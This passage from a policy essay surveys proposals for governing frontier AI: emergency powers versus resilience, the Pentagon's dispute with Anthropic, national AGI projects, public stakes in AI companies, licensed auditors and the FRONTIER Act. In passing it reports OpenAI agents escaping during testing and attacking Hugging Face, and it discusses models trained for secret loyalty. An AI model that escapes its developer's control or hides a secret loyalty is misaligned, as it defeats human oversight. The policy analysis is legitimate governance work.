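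The survey supports part of the legitimacy argument. The people most exposed to the risks are not the ones best placed to control them, and Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough. But the responsibility score combined a group's duty and ability to act with its part in causing the harm, so a developer could score 5 because it creates the danger. Creating the danger gives it no right to decide how much of it others should accept. The survey also can't show how much of the improvement would come from governments, because the second scenario assumed that companies made an effort too.

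Scholars at Brookings, a Washington think tank, differ over which dangers deserve attention first. In September 2026, Brookings published a symposium titled *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* Wheeler argues in Brookings' *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the companies' decisions must serve the public interest. The 2025 Brookings essay favors dealing with more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. Someone could hold both views, since an agency that answers to the public could start with fraud and discrimination while preparing for worse harms.

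### The case against extraordinary powers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, worry about what governments would do with the authority they would have under the legitimacy argument. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks AI is an abnormal technology because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action.

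Kapoor and Narayanan see AI as a "normal technology", meaning that it will change society gradually, through institutions that people control. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. After a model gains an ability, companies still have to build products, reorganize work and deal with existing regulation before the economy changes much, which gives people time to adapt.

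The delays don't apply to criminals, who can use a new model the day it comes out. For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue instead that defenders can also use AI and can prepare for attacks. Thompson accepts their economic forecast but rejects this claim about defenders.

They identify three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

1. It restricts people because of harms that officials expect, before anyone has demonstrated them.
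2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs, and it needs an even stronger one if a less restrictive measure would work. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 had all three features. A statute that required developers to report incidents would have few or none. Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose everything in between. They consider export controls on chips a modest step, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time.

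They mainly argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI abilities out of most people's hands. For nuclear weapons, this took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI, since the techniques are widely known and public models are only months behind the best.

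Kapoor and Narayanan expect a government that insisted on nonproliferation to keep extending its powers, first over open-weight models and then over research. Other powerful digital technologies will follow AI, and each could become a reason for more controls. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop, and whether they would accept, for example, limits on where AI researchers could travel.

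Governments have responded to terrorism with both restraint and expanded powers. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. But the FBI's surveillance powers grew after terrorists began using dynamite. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a society may sometimes choose such powers, but deny that AI misuse requires them.

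### Resilience and its limits

They recommend resilience instead, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When computer worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and repaired it faster, and governments didn't restrict access to the internet. Tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

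For AI, resilience would include helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators find their weaknesses. To prevent biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause disruption, as the internet did when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also admit that governments have invested little in resilience. Building resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. An executive order against an AI company is quicker and puts the burden on the firm that created the risk. They would still rather fix ordinary policymaking, because a government that relies on nonproliferation alone could be left with no defense if a breakthrough made training cheap.

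One objection to resilience, as to trial and error, is that it assumes failures will be survivable. This counts against relying on recovery, but much of what Kapoor and Narayanan propose is prevention, such as screening DNA orders, which could stop a pandemic before it starts. Hugging Face's own defenses stopped OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew about the attack, which is some evidence that resilience can also help against misaligned AI.

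This may not work against a much more capable system, because defenders might not get a second chance against a superintelligence. The slow spread of new products wouldn't help, because a system could escape while its developer was still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did.

Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about burdening the wrong people is also weaker for loss of control than for misuse. A terrorist who misuses a model is more to blame than the company that built it, but if a model escapes human control, the developer may be the only party responsible, so limiting what developers can do would not burden the wrong people.

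Much also depends on whether AI development has a physical bottleneck. Peter Barnett's plan for a halt relies on the supply of advanced training chips being one. Even if a dangerous ability is hard to contain once a public model has it, a government might still prevent the first such model, and that first model might be enough to cause extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest for cyberattacks and other misuse that societies have survived before, and much weaker for superintelligence.

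### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, quarreled with Anthropic over who could set limits on military AI. One disputed use was mass surveillance of citizens, which could help make a tyranny permanent, though neither side was trying to prevent extinction.

Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified work under a contract from June 2024 that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, says in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that the Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept those limits. Officials later decided the limits were too strict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until February 27 to accept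 "all lawful uses". Amodei refused the day before the deadline, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose its contractors. He objected to autonomous weapons because he considered current AI not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

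Ball argues that analysts' time used to be too expensive to spend on ordinary people, but AI makes the same work nearly free, so the same laws now protect much less privacy. A promise to stay within the law therefore gave less protection than it seemed to.

The department's best argument is the legitimacy argument itself. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, so a supplier with no mandate shouldn't have a veto over national defense. An AI supplier also keeps more influence over its product than most weapons makers do, because it decides how the model behaves. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that two of three appeals judges accepted a version of this concern in September, finding it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses that the department thought its contract allowed.

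A month earlier, a federal judge in California had ruled the opposite way on a parallel designation made under a different rule, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September decision, arguing that it exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

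Neither Anthropic nor the department has a good claim to set the final limits on how Claude is used. Anthropic may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers wrong, and the department may then buy from somebody else. That would have settled the contract dispute without giving either side power over the other. The department went further by barring Claude from defense work generally, and it had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. A government with that power could override a safeguard against existential risk as easily as impose one, so democratic authority over AI doesn't guarantee caution.

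Mounk describes a dilemma over who should control advanced AI. A government could use it to watch and manipulate its own citizens, for which nuclear weapons are of little use. But private individuals who controlled it would hold a technology that could threaten national security. Ball prefers private control with light regulation, and compares state ownership of AI to a government owning every bank and being able to see and block every purchase. That is a good reason to fear state ownership, but it doesn't settle who should set the limits on privately owned AI.

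Congress is the natural body to decide how the government may use AI to surveil citizens, because the dispute was largely about what the law ought to allow. But legislators can't foresee every way officials might use AI. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the executive branch to get congressional approval before it deploys AI in certain high-risk ways. At present, if Congress does nothing, officials can go ahead under their own reading of the law, whereas under the proposal they would have to wait. The delay would be a valuable protection against a surveillance program but could be dangerous in a war or a fast-moving cyberattack, so Congress would need to decide beforehand which uses could go ahead without a vote.

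## State-run and state-owned AI projects

A government that builds or owns frontier AI can order a training run stopped or a safeguard removed. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic, for example, it would not have needed to argue with the company about what Claude was allowed to do. This is the strongest form of government leadership, and even people who agree that AI could cause extinction disagree about it. Some of them think only a state can end the race between companies, while others think a state with sole control of superintelligence would be at least as dangerous as the race.

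Much of the writing on the subject concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks.

### How a state could take over

The usual model for a national project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The government would merge the leading companies' work into one program under its command, possibly without buying the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel firms to accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of the materials those contracts need. If the government claimed most of the advanced AI chips this way, nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts dispute whether a president could do this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

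Several governments would found an international project by treaty, then own and fund it jointly. Two models are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that Intelsat's members voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use, and earned a financial return. The Soviet Union and its allies still built a rival network. An international AI project would therefore end the race only if governments also agreed not to build frontier AI at home. Bostrom adds that a project with staff from around the world would struggle to keep its secrets. The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful, and in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) he tentatively judges such a project feasible and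 desirable.

With public equity stakes, the state owns part of the companies, which keep their managers and continue to compete. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes a June 2026 bill that would give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest American AI companies. A public fund would get the shares through a one-time 50 percent tax on the companies' stock, Newsday reports. The bill would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would cast the fund's votes.

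Under soft nationalization, the state uses its power over companies as a customer and regulator without taking ownership of them. Bostrom describes how the US government controls arms makers such as Lockheed Martin. The government is their main buyer, decides which employees get security clearances, and stations inspectors in their factories. It can also put its own orders ahead of other customers' and restrict foreign investors' votes. In 2026, officials used some of these methods on AI companies when they applied export rules against Fable and barred Claude from defense work.

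### One project in place of many

Supporters of a national project mainly argue that a single developer has no domestic competitor to outrun. Companies have weakened their promises to pause because a rival might not pause too. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government project could set one danger threshold and keep to it, because it would not risk being overtaken by a less careful company. It also would not have to release a model early to satisfy investors.

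Some supporters compare building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which a few are fatal. Every extra project is another draw. If each of four projects has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 19 percent. But developers use similar methods, so their chances are probably not independent. If the same hidden flaw would lead either all four projects or none to cause a catastrophe, four are no more dangerous than one. An extra developer can also reduce the risk, such as by finding a reliable alignment method and sharing it, or by running an experiment that convinces everyone else to stop.

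*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from the nonprofit Forethought, agrees that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, and a single project would remove that reason.

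Security is the other main argument for a single project. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found companies may be unable to protect their weights from a well-funded foreign state without government help. A single project would mean fewer security systems that could fail, and it could use the government's best defenses.

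A merged project would also be a more tempting target. Forethought expects that model weights would be harder to steal but that China would try sooner and with more effort, so merging the companies might do more to keep the weights from terrorists and small states than from China. The government could get much of the security benefit without a merger by providing strong security to several private companies or requiring it of them.

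### A race between states

Nationalization would replace a race between companies with a race between countries, chiefly the United States and China. The 2013 race model gives a rough idea of how that might change the risk of disaster, which in the model grows with the number of teams and with their enmity (measured from 0 to 1). The table shows the chance of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and the maximum capability, *μ*, is 1.

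| Number of teams | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Three | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Five | 33% | 60% | 80% |

If five companies have an enmity of 0.5, replacing them with two governments at maximum enmity lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent. If the companies' enmity is only 0.3, the same change raises the risk from 33 to 50 percent. The two races are equally dangerous when the companies' enmity is 0.4.

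Governments plausibly feel more enmity toward their rivals than companies do, though nobody has measured this. If a company loses the race, its owners lose money, and they can protect themselves by buying shares in its rivals, whereas a government that loses may fear for its country's independence.

The model leaves out negotiation, which supporters of state projects count on. Two governments can sign a treaty more easily than a dozen companies in different countries can agree to slow down. Even hostile governments have cooperated on inspections, as when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. But a government that can regulate its companies can also bargain on their behalf. Governments used the Montreal Protocol to restrain private chemical manufacturers without nationalizing them. A secret military project might make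 a treaty harder to reach, because foreign inspectors would probably find it harder to check than a company that sells its models to the public.

Public money and pooled chips could also bring dangerous AI sooner. As an invented example, suppose the leading American company would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If merging American companies saves 6 months, the American lead grows from 6 months to 12, and the extra time can go to safety work. Forethought calls this effect somewhat paradoxical, since speeding up reduces the pressure to race. But if China responds by merging its companies and also saves 6 months, the lead shrinks back to 6 months, and both countries have 6 months less to solve alignment.

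Even a long lead is useful only if the government is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. A president who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

Some supporters expect a state-run project to slow AI development, because a large bureaucracy would slow the companies down. The Manhattan Project is weak evidence either way. It sped up work on the bomb because it started from almost nothing, whereas an AI project would take over companies that already move very fast.

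The Manhattan Project is more useful as a warning about how officials weigh risk. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several of its scientists later blamed its lack of caution on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. Before the first test, the project accepted what its physicists thought was a tiny risk that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The public had no say in that decision. Scientists had little say in the bomb's later use, since a panel of four physicists could only advise the committee on using it, and petitions from scientists who opposed using it on Japan had no effect.

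Officials may also care less about existential risk than some developers do. The commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024 wanted to win a race. In the dispute over Claude, the government wanted to remove limits on military use that the developer wanted to keep. Other officials, such as Britain's prime minister, have taken the danger seriously. Safety under a national project would therefore depend heavily on who was in office when the most dangerous decisions had to be made.

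### One government in control

The most serious objection to a national project is that a government which had solved alignment and controlled the only superintelligence could use it to stay in power forever. That would itself be an existential catastrophe. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse an order or join a revolt. AI that did all of their work would remove that check.

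Forethought gives several reasons why a single project would increase this danger. A company with competitors has to sell good models to stay in business, so people outside it gain some of the same power, whereas a single project could keep its best models to itself. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover that someone had trained a model to be secretly loyal to one person. The project would also work so closely with the White House that neither would be much of a check on the other.

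A careful design could reduce these dangers. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But such rules would last only as long as the government chose to keep them. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. Secrecy would make the problem worse. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, didn't learn about it until after President Roosevelt died.

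How much this counts against a national project depends on what would happen otherwise. If one company would win the race anyway, there would be a monopoly either way, and a state project might be safer because voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. If several developers would stay close together, merging them would remove an existing protection against concentrated power. Forethought's best guess is that merging Western projects would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. Forethought is very uncertain about this, but warns readers against being confident that a merger would be good.

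### Safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the United States could make AGI development safer if it centralizes it, but takes no position on whether it should. The paper draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. It doesn't report how many people took part or where they disagreed, so it is better read as one researcher's proposals than as a consensus.

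The paper announces four priorities but sets out only three. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly, and plan from the start for what will happen once AGI exists. Seven safety features follow:

1. **Information escalation.** Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. An emergency channel carries urgent warnings, and employees can formally challenge a decision through a representative who keeps them anonymous.
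2. **Pause protocols.** Any technical employee can halt a training run for a short time, and longer halts need approval from more senior people. The president can also order a halt.
3. **Board oversight.** A civilian-led board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or forbids large training runs and risky internal uses of a model.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether the project follows its safety rules, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
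5. **A geopolitics division.** A separate office tracks foreign progress and prepares for crises such as the theft of a model or a threat of war.
6. **A verification project.** A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty that limits AI.
7. **A plan for automated research.** The board decides how much authority AI systems may have over research and how far they may speed it up.

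Several of these features address failures that have already happened. With the first two in place, the warning that OpenAI's managers overlooked before the Hugging Face attack would have gone to the board, the auditors and the risk monitors, and any engineer could have stopped the test. The emergency channel copies one that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

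The fifth feature responds to the Manhattan Project's mistakes. People building AGI have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress, since it helps them get money and permission to hurry. A separate office would have less reason to exaggerate. The seventh feature addresses the limits of human attention. If AI made research 30 times faster, the project might need 30 times as many hours of human review to keep up.

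The pause protocols require technical staff to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe, at several checkpoints, including before training starts and before anyone in the project uses the finished model. The project can continue only if a supermajority of the board approves. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Obeying these rules would therefore delay AGI, so a government that had founded the project to win a race would have a strong reason to weaken them.

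The features do much less to prevent tyranny. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as outside the paper's scope, but does advise the project to plan for a power grab by insiders, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That plan fails if the person seizing power also commands the military. The board judges only technical safety and leaves strategic decisions about how to use AI to others, so a model that perfectly obeyed a would-be dictator could pass every checkpoint.

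Most of these features don't depend on state ownership. A law could require a private company to have an independent board and a team that estimates risk, and to give engineers the right to stop a training run. State ownership also removes domestic competition, which makes the rules easier to follow.

### Bostrom's open investment model

Bostrom proposes an open global investment model, which would keep AGI development in private companies and encourage people and governments all over the world to own shares in them. The companies would adopt stronger internal governance than ordinary companies have and reduce the risk that a government will seize them. They would work under a government's rules for responsible AI, and governments would add whatever international agreements they could reach.

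In one version, there is a single American company. Anyone could buy basic shares with one vote each, and citizens of countries that had signed a responsible AI agreement could buy shares with more votes. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could also invest, perhaps up to 20 percent each. The United States would keep the power to stop unsafe products and even to halt the development of more advanced models, but would promise not to nationalize the company.

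Investors would need a reason to trust that promise. Bostrom suggests putting some data centers abroad and giving foreign governments digital keys that keep the American ones running. Suppose nine countries each hold a key and the American data centers need signals from at least four of them. At least six countries would then have to withhold their signals to shut those data centers down.

Letting other countries own part of the leading American AI company is meant to make the race between states less desperate. China, for example, would share in the company's profits and have some say in its decisions. Bostrom doesn't expect this to make rivals abandon their own projects at present, but he thinks it could make those projects smaller or less urgent. If everyone came to see that a race would probably end in disaster, shared ownership might help persuade them to stop.

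Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 96 percent of people who live elsewhere. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership, whereas it would be 0.96 for a national project in which every American had an equal stake. The difference is small, and the first figure is a rough estimate. If overall inequality is similar, the comparison also rates a thousand votes held by one rich investor as no worse than a thousand votes spread across the citizens of another country, though many people would find the second arrangement more legitimate.

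The model has other weak points, several of which Bostrom concedes. People in poor countries would have very little influence. The American government could still refuse to sell the best AI abroad, so rivals would have a reason to continue their own projects. Regulation may also be too slow once AI starts improving quickly, in which case the company and the government would have to work closely together. That would bring back some of the concentration of power the model is supposed to avoid.

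Open investment doesn't end the commercial race by itself. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several, and several would continue to race. If there were only one, the government would have to obstruct its competitors or let it buy them, and the company would become the kind of monopoly that makes a national project dangerous.

Wide ownership could also make caution harder. Bostrom wants powerful people to hold shares so that they will resist confiscation, but the same people would lose money in a long pause and might resist that too. Likewise, data centers abroad would protect investors from a greedy American government, but they might also keep running after a responsible government ordered a halt.

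Bostrom thinks the present arrangement is already fairly close to the model, so the model is mainly useful in practice as an argument against nationalization. In 2026, the arrangement moved closer to the model when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, but further from it when the forced withdrawal of Fable made investors' property less secure.

### Stakes and seizures in 2026

State ownership of AI companies entered mainstream American politics in the summer of 2026, mostly as a way to share wealth. On June 5, President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). The next day, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) described talks about a stake in OpenAI, though the details were not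 yet final.

OpenAI itself had encouraged the idea of a government stake. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company had discussed a public wealth fund with White House officials for more than a year. Under the proposal, OpenAI would donate 1 to 5 percent of its shares, and citizens would receive part of the returns. In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman wanted the other leading companies to give 5 percent as well. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). None of these reports describes a completed deal.

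A 5 percent stake would give the government little control over safety, but it would give it a financial reason to want AI companies to grow. If a company were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, and a safety rule that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the government $10 billion.

Sanders's bill would give the public much more power. Its aim, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, is to let the commission "block decisions that hurt the American people". With exactly half of the votes, the commission could stop any proposal that needed a majority shareholder vote, though it could not pass anything alone. Shareholders rarely vote on whether to train a model, so the commission would have to influence safety mainly through its choice of directors. Since the president would nominate the commission's members, a president with a friendly Senate could gain great influence over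 every large AI company.

Half-ownership could reduce the externality, because the public would have a voice in the decisions that endanger it. But the bill would also pay every American about $1,000 a year from a 5 percent dividend on a $7 trillion fund ($350 billion divided among 340 million people). If a pause halved the dividend, everyone would get about $500 less that year, while nobody could see the catastrophe the pause had prevented. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) makes the related objection that the government would gain both major control over AI companies and an incentive to make sure they never fail.

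Opposition to public stakes in AI companies doesn't follow party lines. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President Vance said Trump supports giving the American people a stake. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting federal ownership after years of calling Democrats socialists. The free-market R Street Institute rejects government ownership of AI as one more form of central control.

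Some on the left want the state to take over AI companies completely. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) attacks Anthropic for a proposed standard under which, as Ackerman reads it, regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. After some readers took the column for a bailout plan, Ackerman explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the goal was expropriation.

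Taking the companies without paying would almost certainly violate the US Constitution, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Buying them would cost about $14 trillion, if Sanders is right that half of the industry is worth $7 trillion. That is about twice what the federal government spends in a year. Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming part of the national security state. Nationalization would give the security agencies full control of it, unless Congress put the companies under a civilian body that those agencies could not command.

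## Proposals that divide the work between governments and developers

Most proposals divide the work between governments and developers. They differ in who sets the safety standard, who checks whether a developer meets it, and who can stop a model that fails. Few people in the debate want the state to ignore AI companies, leaving all three tasks to developers, or to own the companies and do all three itself.

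### Help without orders

In an enabling role, the state leaves these decisions to developers and tries to help them decide well. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, listed ways governments could help. He was nervous about most of the ways they might get involved, because nobody knew much about the situations that would matter most. He also thought governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, and he feared officials would care more about beating other countries than about dangers all countries share.

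His first advice was therefore to avoid premature action, including spending public money on making AI more capable. Beyond that, he suggested that governments:

- hire and train people who take the largest risks seriously;
- gather intelligence on how advanced other countries' AI is;
- pay for alignment research through science and defense agencies, two of which together spend more than $10 billion a year;
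- keep open the option of monitoring and regulating AI later;
- get to know leading researchers and companies before a crisis;
- help companies protect their models from theft.

Most of these measures are cheap and easy to reverse, but those involving security and intelligence could do more harm than they appear to. Karnofsky thought governments might enforce strong security at key companies, which would go beyond an enabling role. Intelligence that a rival is far behind can calm a race, but mistaken intelligence can start one, as the Manhattan Project's scientists found.

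Later that year, Britain asked seven companies to publish safety policies in nine areas before its AI summit. One response, from people who thought AI was on course for disaster, called most of these requests fine and the companies' answers inadequate. It also proposed much more drastic steps than Karnofsky's, saying governments should limit the computing power and capabilities of developers' models, gather AI chips where officials could monitor them, and halt the development of better chips indefinitely. It called for governments to set up independent risk assessments and decide in advance what to do if a developer announced that it could not safely go on, because small research groups might be close behind by then and one company's decision to stop would solve little.

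A panel of actuaries would estimate how dangerous each company was, without weighing the value of its products. In theory, companies could then pay premiums for that danger directly to the public. People would receive this money before any disaster, whereas no one could collect damages after human extinction.

The two lists differ on alignment research, which Karnofsky wanted governments to fund. The response left it out on the grounds that neither companies nor officials were likely to be able to tell whether it was succeeding. If that is right, public grants could pay for a lot of research that makes nobody safer. The same doubt applies to any law that requires developers to prove a model safe, because somebody has to judge the proof.

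Karnofsky's caution made more sense when less was known. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay that measures to preserve options, such as disclosure laws and export controls, had felt like all that was possible but were not enough. A government that now wants to do more will still need the expertise Karnofsky told governments to build.

### Licensing the inspectors

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way to regulate AI that doesn't require officials to master it. In what they call regulatory markets, the government sets the required outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the license of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes.

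For driverless cars, the outcome might be a maximum number of deaths per billion miles. Officials could count the deaths each year and see which private regulators had clients that crashed too often, without knowing how the cars worked. This is a good answer to the objection that governments lack technical knowledge. Private regulators could also pay higher salaries than an agency and change their methods without waiting for a legislature.

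Existential risk is a much harder case, because the government cannot compare regulators by counting extinctions. It would have to use substitutes, such as test scores or the number of times agents escape from test environments. Regulators would then compete to improve those numbers, which may not reflect the actual risk.

Some bills include parts of the idea. The original version of California's SB 813 of 2025 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would license outside auditors but let the government set more of the standards.

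Mingdong He objects to licensing more generally. Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026) describes a paper in which He distinguishes rules that prohibit conduct from rules that license it. He cites evidence from Europe's privacy law that compliance costs fall steadily as firms get bigger. He accepts official authorization for medicines, but not for frontier AI research. Prohibitions are attractive partly because legislators could forbid an act without first agreeing on how large the overall risk is. But for loss of control, it is hard to say which act to forbid. A law can ban running agents without monitoring, but a ban on building a model that escapes would apply only after one had escaped.

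Private inspection can also create a conflict of interest, because an AI evaluator that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies were in a similar position before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

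Even honest evaluations can be misleading if a developer hires several evaluators and publishes only the best result. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one evaluator's test by luck. If the developer hires five evaluators whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 67 percent. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to register each evaluation before it starts and send every result to the regulator.

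An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can work. Industrial plants there had to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues arranged for some plants to get randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The same method should help with AI, but it needs enough competent evaluators, and few organizations can test a frontier model for loss of control. Judging whether a model is hiding something is also far harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

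Independent researchers offer another check, but they usually break a developer's terms of use when they try to get past a model's safeguards. The developer can close their accounts, and they risk lawsuits or prosecution under American laws against hacking and breaking digital locks. A safe harbor would remove these threats for researchers who met conditions such as leaving users' data alone and telling the developer about a dangerous flaw before publishing it. In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking developers to promise a safe harbor.

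Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the main hacking law for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and testing whether a model deceives people may not count as security research. A statute could cover both problems, though it would need a way to exclude attackers who falsely claim to be researchers. Even a statute wouldn't give researchers access to unreleased models, so safe harbors can't replace inspectors inside the company.

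### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, is the main safety bill before Congress. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that officials could change as the technology develops. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The very largest, which according to PolicyRisk are those with more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. An under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers and write the detailed rules.

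According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models used only internally. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

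The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on October 16 sets almost the same threshold of harm. The two differ mainly in who evaluates a model and who can stop it.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models | Firms with a federal license | Firms that register and certify themselves |
| Who sets standards for evaluators | The Commerce Department | Nobody, unless Congress passes another law |
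| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

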